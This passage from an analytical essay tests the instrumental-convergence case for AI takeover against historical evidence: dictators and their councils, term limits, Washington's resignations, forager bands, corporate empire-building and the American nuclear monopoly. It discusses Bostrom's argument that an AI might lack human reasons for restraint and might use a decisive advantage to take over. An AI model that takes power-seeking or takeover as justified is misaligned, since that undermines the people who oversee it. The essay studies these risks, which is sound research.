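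The allies' hold on a dictator is weak, however, and Svolik explains how some dictators escape it. Suppose a dictator has agreed to share decisions with a ruling council and then starts making appointments alone. No court can enforce the agreement, so the council can only respond by removing the dictator by force. The appointments may not seem worth the risk of a failed coup, which would have terrible consequences for the plotters. If the council lets the appointments stand, the dictator becomes a little stronger and the next coup a little less likely to succeed. After several such steps, there may be nobody left who can credibly threaten the dictator. Svolik calls such rulers established autocrats and gives Stalin as an example. Their inner circles seldom overthrow them. Stalin's rule ended with a stroke, Saddam Hussein's with a foreign occupation and Muammar Qaddafi's with an uprising.

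Few dictators get that far, because several attempts in a row have to succeed. Regular meetings of a politburo or council make it harder still, since the allies can see a grab for power early. Svolik's theory therefore offers a reason why a dictator who wants more power could look moderate for years: the allies restrain them. But it isn't evidence that dictators want more power, because Svolik assumes from the start that they want to take power from their allies.

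Leaders who seize power are also more likely to lose it irregularly. Using a database of political leaders from 1945 to 2015, *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* reports that 158 of the 308 who came to power irregularly also left irregularly, compared with 213 of the 1,472 who came to power by regular means.

### What awaits a ruler who leaves

A ruler who doesn't much enjoy office may still cling to it if leaving means prison. Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz of Mauritania once said he was not afraid to change the constitution, but he left on time in 2019, and a court later jailed him for illicit enrichment. Other presidents have probably noticed what happened to him. Versteeg and colleagues cite research by the political scientist Alexandre Debs, who found that leaders are more likely to step down if they know they will be treated well afterwards.

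Suppose staying in office is worth 1 to a ruler, a failed attempt to stay is worth 0, and retirement is worth v, somewhere in between. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it is worth p on average, so the ruler tries to stay only if p is greater than v. A ruler who expects a comfortable retirement, with v at 0.8, leaves even with a two-thirds chance of staying. If the same ruler likes office just as much but expects a trial, and v falls to 0.1, a one-in-five chance is enough to make an attempt worthwhile.

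What presidents face after leaving office makes it harder to infer their motives from whether they stay or leave. A third try to stay, but some of them may mainly want to avoid jail. That is still power-seeking of the kind instrumental convergence describes, in which power is a means to survival, but it is much weaker evidence of a drive to dominate. A president who leaves quietly for a well-paid retirement may like power as much as one who stays.

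### Washington goes home

The most famous case on the other side is George Washington, who gave up power twice. In 1783, having won the war against Britain, he resigned as commander of the army and went back to his plantation. The year before, an officer had suggested that he become king, and Washington had rebuked him. In 1796 he declined to run for a third term as president, though no law barred him from running and he would almost certainly have won.

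Historians give several reasons for Washington's decision to step down. He was 64, tired, and hurt by newspaper attacks. He had wanted to retire in 1792 and had James Madison draft a farewell address, but his colleagues persuaded him to stay. He also seems to have worried that if he died in office, Americans would come to expect presidents to serve for life. He did not oppose long tenure in principle. In a 1788 letter to the Marquis de Lafayette, he argued against excluding from office anyone whom the public might need in an emergency.

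Garry Wills, in *Cincinnatus* (1984), and the historian Gordon Wood both stress Washington's concern for his reputation. Gentlemen of his time admired Cincinnatus, the Roman who was said to have saved the city as dictator and then returned to his farm. Washington gained enormous trust by behaving the same way, and Wills thinks he understood this very well. He may have left because he didn't want to rule, or because he would lose the good opinion of people he respected if he stayed. In the second case, his restraint depended partly on those people, and he might have stayed if they had admired Caesar instead.

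Washington was also never offered secure and total control. In 1796 he turned down four more years in an office that Congress and the courts limited. In 1783 he turned down the chance to lead an unpaid army against thirteen states that had just fought a war over being ruled from above. His case is still strong evidence that a capable and ambitious person can decline more power when more is available.

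Presidents before Franklin Roosevelt voluntarily followed George Washington's two-term example, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump 2028 Could The Us President Really Go For A Third Term* (2025). This slightly overstates their restraint. Ulysses Grant sought a third term in 1880, but his party refused to nominate him. Theodore Roosevelt, who had served nearly two terms, ran again in 1912 and lost. Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940 and later a fourth. The custom lasted until a president popular enough to break it chose to do so, and the country then replaced it with a law.

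### Bands without chiefs

For most of human history there was no office to give up. Many of the mobile hunter-gatherers whom anthropologists have studied have no chief who can give orders, and adult men treat one another more or less as equals. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that people do naturally want to rule. On his account, some people in these bands try to dominate, and the rest join together to keep them down. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy.

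People start with mild methods, such as gossiping about a man who acts superior, mocking him, or ignoring his orders. The anthropologist Richard Lee described how, among the !Kung of the Kalahari, everyone tells a hunter who brings home a large animal that it is scrawny, to keep him from becoming arrogant. If a bully persists, the band may shun him, move away without him or, in extreme cases, kill him. Weapons help, because a weaker man with a spear can kill a stronger one, especially if friends help him.

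Boehm's evidence comes from reports by many different observers, and not every execution they describe stopped a would-be chief, because bands punish thieves and murderers in the same ways. It is also uncertain how closely recent foragers resemble ancient ones. But people would hardly put so much effort into modesty if nobody ever tried to rise above the others. One bully in a band of thirty is enough to make sanctions worth having, so their existence doesn't show that most people want to be chief. The other 29 may only want to be left alone, as most participants did in Neri and Rommeswinkel's experiment. In Boehm's view, these bands were equal because people who disliked being ruled were willing to act together against anyone who tried to rule them.

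## How far firms and states expand

A company can do things that no single person could, such as designing an airliner or running a thousand supermarkets. If ability and a goal were enough to make an agent seek total control, companies should have sought it by now. Grace makes this argument by rewriting the standard case for AI catastrophe with corporations in place of AI systems. In this version, corporations pursue goals because goal-directed behaviour makes money. Nobody knows how to give a corporation goals that fully match human values, and one that pursues only revenue might profit for a while before it had enough influence to do blatant harm. Corporations also exceed any individual's abilities, so the argument concludes that they should gradually accumulate resources until they control the future.

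Almost nobody believes that conclusion. As Grace says, corporations seek power and this causes problems, but people and other organisations keep the problems more or less under control. The argument therefore "proves too much about corporations".

Grace expects the reply that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in, and that they aren't smart or coherent enough to destroy the world. She answers that the argument about AI must then state these differences, so that it applies to AI systems and not to corporations. She is right, and the missing premises aren't hard to supply. Carlsmith's framework already includes the assumption that AI could take over very easily, which no corporation can do. But these premises make the argument harder to defend. Corporations already outperform individual humans, so saying that AI will too is not enough. Proponents have to show that AI will be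 so much more capable or unified than corporations that the usual restraints fail.

Corporations may also be under control only because others control them. The useful cases are those in which a check on a firm weakened.

### Managers with less to fear

Some economists in the 1950s and 1960s modelled managers as empire builders, who would enlarge their firms beyond what shareholders wanted if nobody stopped them. One check on this is the hostile takeover, in which an outsider buys control of a badly run firm and often replaces its managers. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty American states passed laws that made such takeovers harder. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) used these laws to study how managers behave when the threat of a takeover is weaker.

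Each law covered firms incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their factories were. So the economists could compare a Delaware company's factory in New York with a California company's factory there, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. Both factories faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware company's managers were newly protected.

Managers protected from takeovers raised wages by about 1% for production workers and 4% for office staff. The yearly rate at which they closed or sold plants fell by about two percentage points from roughly 9%, and the rate at which they opened or bought plants fell by about two points from roughly 7%. The firms ended up no larger, and their productivity and profitability declined. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager prefers a quiet life to building an empire. The only sign of empire building they found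 was a rise of around a tenth in head-office employment.

This looks like good evidence of unwillingness, because managers didn't expand their firms more when a check on them weakened. But it describes the average manager, and a few empire builders could matter more than all the others. Researchers also dispute whether the laws had much effect. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, found that the results of nine earlier studies using such laws changed substantially once they accounted for firms' other takeover defences and for court rulings. Baker (2025), in *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, found scant evidence of any reliable effect. Boards could already use a "poison pill", which dilutes a raider's stake by letting the other shareholders buy new shares cheaply. If the laws added little to that, managers gained no real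 freedom, and their failure to build empires doesn't show what they would do if they had it.

### Buying a rival to shut it down

A firm can also gain power over a market without growing much. In the early 2000s, the drug company Questcor had an American monopoly on a type of hormone drug used to treat infantile spasms and other conditions. In 2013 it bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor and then did not develop it. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma set out to measure how often this happens in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021).

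An invented example shows why buying a rival project to shut it down can be profitable. Suppose a monopolist earns 100, and a start-up needs to spend 10 to finish a rival drug. If separate firms sold the two drugs, each would earn 40. The project is therefore worth 30 to the start-up's owners, but stopping it is worth 60 to the monopolist, so any price in between suits both. Once the monopolist owns the project, finishing it might raise income from 100 to 105, which doesn't cover the cost of 10, so the monopolist drops it. In a crowded market, no price would suit both firms. If the established firm earns 15 and one more competitor would reduce that to 13, it would pay at most 2 for a project worth 3 to the start-up.

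Cunningham and colleagues followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. When the buyer already had a drug or project that targeted the same kind of illness in the same way, development of the acquired drug was 23.4% less likely to continue than after other acquisitions. The drop occurred mainly when the buyer had few competitors and many years left on its patent, as the theory predicts. It also appeared when the start-up had only one drug, so buyers weren't simply picking the best of several. They estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample, or about 46 to 63 a year, were made to eliminate a competitor.

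These firms want power as a means, as instrumental convergence predicts, but only over one market. American companies must notify the authorities of acquisitions above a certain value, and purchases of overlapping drug projects cluster just below that threshold. Deals below the threshold also led to far more abandoned drugs. The buyers evidently anticipated the review and avoided it, so at least some of the restraint above the threshold probably comes from the regulators.

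### A company with an army

The English East India Company, chartered in 1600, faced much weaker checks than a modern drug firm, but its early history doesn't look like steady expansion toward empire. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughal Empire, which then ruled most of India, and lost. It had to pay a fine and ask the emperor's pardon, and for the next half-century it mostly kept to trade.

Mughal power collapsed after 1707. In 1757 an East India Company force under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, with help from local bankers and a general who had changed sides. In 1765 the emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. Taxes paid for soldiers, who could take more land to tax, and by the early nineteenth century the Company had an army of roughly 200,000. This expansion suggests that the Mughal army had done much to restrain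 the Company, though an observer in 1720 might have thought it a trading firm that had learned to keep the peace.

The East India Company's directors in London often opposed conquest because wars were expensive. In the late 1760s they warned officials in India that each acquisition beyond Bengal would lead to another, until the Company could be secure only by ruling the whole country. But letters took months to arrive, and officers in India could make a fortune from a war, as Clive had, so the Company expanded partly against the directors' wishes.

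Parliament eventually brought the Company under control. In 1773 it lent money to the nearly bankrupt Company and imposed some supervision in return. In 1784 it created a government board to oversee Indian affairs and declared schemes of conquest "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation", but the conquests continued. The Company lost its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trading business in 1833. After the rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over its territories.

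Grace can cite the Company as a dangerous corporation that a state subdued, but that took a century after Plassey, and Parliament was protecting British interests. The people of Bengal had no comparable way to restrain the Company, which kept collecting taxes through the famine of 1770 while a large part of the population starved. If AI systems are to be "under control" in the sense that corporations are, it matters a good deal who controls them.

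### Enough power, or as much as possible

The international relations theorists Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer both start from the fact that states have no government above them, but they disagree about how much power states will seek.

Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that great powers want as much power as they can get. They mainly want to survive, but nobody will rescue them if another state attacks, and they can never be sure what their rivals intend. They are therefore safest when they are so strong that no one can threaten them. Mearsheimer doesn't expect them to attack all the time, since they weigh the likely losses and wait for good opportunities. He also thinks that oceans make it almost impossible to conquer the world, so a state can realistically hope to dominate only its own region.

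Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states care first about keeping their position and seek enough power to be secure. A state that grows too strong frightens the others into joining forces against it, as Napoleon's France did, and may end up less safe.

Waltz's states resemble satisficers, but they stop gaining power only because other states would punish them for going further, so this report classes their restraint as inability. If no coalition could form against them, they would lose that reason to stop, which is why Waltz himself distrusted unbalanced power. Both theories treat power as a means to survival, as Omohundro and Bostrom do for AI. The two theories disagree about whether gaining more power makes a state safer.

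The history of the United States offers evidence for both sides. The country spread across a continent by purchase, war and the seizure of Native American land. According to Fazal's *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), it no longer had clear ambitions for more territory by the time Woodrow Wilson became president in 1913. Mearsheimer would say that it already dominated its region. Yet it left Canada alone, although Canada was next door, rich in resources and far weaker. Trade could supply most of what an invasion would have brought, at much less expense.

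### Smaller conquests

Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to conquer entire countries became rare after the Second World War, but attempts to take parts of them remained fairly common. This only partly supports the view of many scholars that a norm against conquest took hold after the war. Before 1945, an attacker often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, attackers have more often seized a small area, preferably one without a garrison, and hoped that the victim wouldn't go to war over it.

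Altman's newer data cover 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 and show the same pattern (Dickey Center, *Dan Altman*, 2026). Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was an exception. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls it an outlier because Russia tried to capture a whole sovereign country, and warns that other powers may be tempted by conquest if Russia is allowed to keep the territory it took.

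Small seizures of territory have continued while large ones have faded, which suggests that the decline owes much to the risk of a large war and not just to a belief that conquest is wrong. But the small seizures aren't very good evidence of a hunger for power. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the value of the land usually can't explain them. They trace many to officers who want to advance their careers by being seen to take territory, a problem the East India Company's directors also faced.

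### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) uses this period to ask whether a group with a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to take over the world, would use it. He suggests that the United States may have had such an advantage or been able to gain one. It could have built up its arsenal as fast as possible, then threatened to destroy the industry behind any other country's nuclear programme, and carried out the threat if necessary.

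Bertrand Russell, who had long campaigned against war, and the mathematician John von Neumann both favoured something like this, and advocated threatening or launching a first strike. In 1946 the American government proposed a gentler option, the Baruch plan. An international agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology, and the great powers would have given up their vetoes over punishing violators. The United States would have surrendered its nuclear monopoly, but only once the controls were working. Stalin, who expected that he and his allies would be outvoted, rejected the plan.

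The arsenal was much smaller than the word "monopoly" suggests. The figures come from *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a history of the confrontation:

| Year | American nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 American bombers could carry atomic bombs, and they needed foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the teams together could ready only two a day, so preparing the 1948 stockpile would have taken more than three weeks. After taking over Strategic Air Command late that year, General Curtis LeMay ordered a practice attack in which no crew hit its target. Half the simulated bombs would have missed by more than 10,100 feet, about three kilometres. Planners often didn't know how few bombs there were. *The Early War Plans*, in Air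 & Space Forces Magazine, describes one early plan that called for dropping 196 bombs on 20 Soviet cities when the United States had only nine bombs.

The Soviet Union had about 175 divisions, and the United States had the equivalent of two in Germany. American intelligence thought the Red Army could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months. American planners expected to retreat, bomb Soviet industry for a long time and then raise an army to retake Europe. They did not think atomic bombing alone would win the war.

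Fear also restrained the Soviet Union. It could have won quickly in Germany, but it withdrew from Iran in 1946, dropped its demands on Turkey and ended the Berlin blockade after an airlift defeated it. Soviet leaders privately worried that a war would turn nuclear. For four years, each state had a military capability that the other feared, so their caution is weak evidence of what either would have liked to do.

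### Was there anything to refuse?

A commenter in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group that Grace ran on Bostrom's book, argued that if the United States couldn't have won, its failure to conquer the world is no more impressive than anyone else's. The commenter doubted that losing a few cities would have defeated the Soviet Union, which had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Another commenter thought the United States could have kept bombing while it built more weapons, and so come to dominate the world.

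The figures support the sceptic for most of the period. The case is less clear by 1949, when the United States had 170 bombs and new long-range bombers were entering service, but the Red Army could still have taken Western Europe in reply. But a government that wanted to rule the world would have tried to turn its nuclear monopoly into a decisive advantage, and the United States did not try very hard. It sent most of its soldiers home within two years of the war's end and had only 13 bombs in 1947. It had the money to do more, since its economy was still almost three times the size of the Soviet one in 1949. This is some evidence of unwillingness, although it may have been voters and soldiers' families who were unwilling, and who acted as a check on any leader with grander plans.

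American officials gave both kinds of reason. Harry Truman kept the bombs out of military hands in peacetime and hoped for a while that some form of international control would emerge. In 1948 he said he prayed that he would never have to use them again, but that he would if necessary. In the spring of 1950, after the first Soviet test, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* estimated that within four years the Soviet Union would be able to do serious damage to vital centres of the United States. This gave anyone considering a first strike a reason to act soon. The document still rejected preventive war, because many Americans would find it repugnant and because the bombing probably wouldn't make the Soviet government give in. Since both reasons favoured restraint, the case doesn't show which was stronger.

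### Why a winner might hold back

Bostrom lists several reasons why a human organisation might not use a decisive advantage, and argues that each may not apply to an AI.

People and governments usually value each further gain less than the last. A state won't typically risk all its territory for a 10% chance of ten times as much. An agent that valued territory in proportion to its size would be indifferent to that bet at 10% and would take it at 11%. If the agent's satisfaction instead grew with the square root of its territory, ten times as much would be only about 3.2 times as good, so the chance of success would have to exceed about 32% for the bet to be worth taking. Bostrom argues that an AI's goals might have no such diminishing returns, which would make long shots worth taking.

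Humans also don't always try to maximise something. They settle for a good enough outcome, refuse certain acts whatever the benefits, or do what their role seems to require. They are also uncertain about the consequences of their actions. Revolutions often disappoint the people who start them, which makes others hesitate before doing something drastic and irreversible. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might see the consequences more clearly.

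The difficulty of sharing the gains can also deter people from seizing power together. Suppose 60 members of a group of 100 seize power from the rest. Then 35 of the 60 could expel the other 25, and 20 of those 35 could expel the other 15. A conspirator who can't predict these later splits has a one-in-three chance of being among the final 20, and may prefer to keep the old rules. In Svolik's account, dictators have the same problem with their allies. Many AI systems with different goals might have it too, though a single unified AI would not.

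This shows only that an AI could lack these restraints. Whether a particular system does depends on its goals and decision rules. A system that settles for a good enough outcome, or refuses certain acts, would have some of the same reasons to stop expanding as a human group.

Bostrom's last reason for restraint is the harm and expense of conquest, and here the difference between humans and AI matters less. Trying to conquer the world by nuclear war in the 1940s would have killed appalling numbers of people, consumed vast sums of money and burdened the attackers' consciences. If a country were so far ahead that it could disarm every other one at the press of a button, with nobody hurt and almost nothing damaged, Bostrom expects that a first strike would be much more tempting. A country with an even greater lead might not need to threaten anyone, because its propaganda could persuade most people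 elsewhere to give up their weapons voluntarily. If it did this for everyone's benefit, for instance to replace arms races with a fair world government, Bostrom isn't sure there would be a good moral objection.
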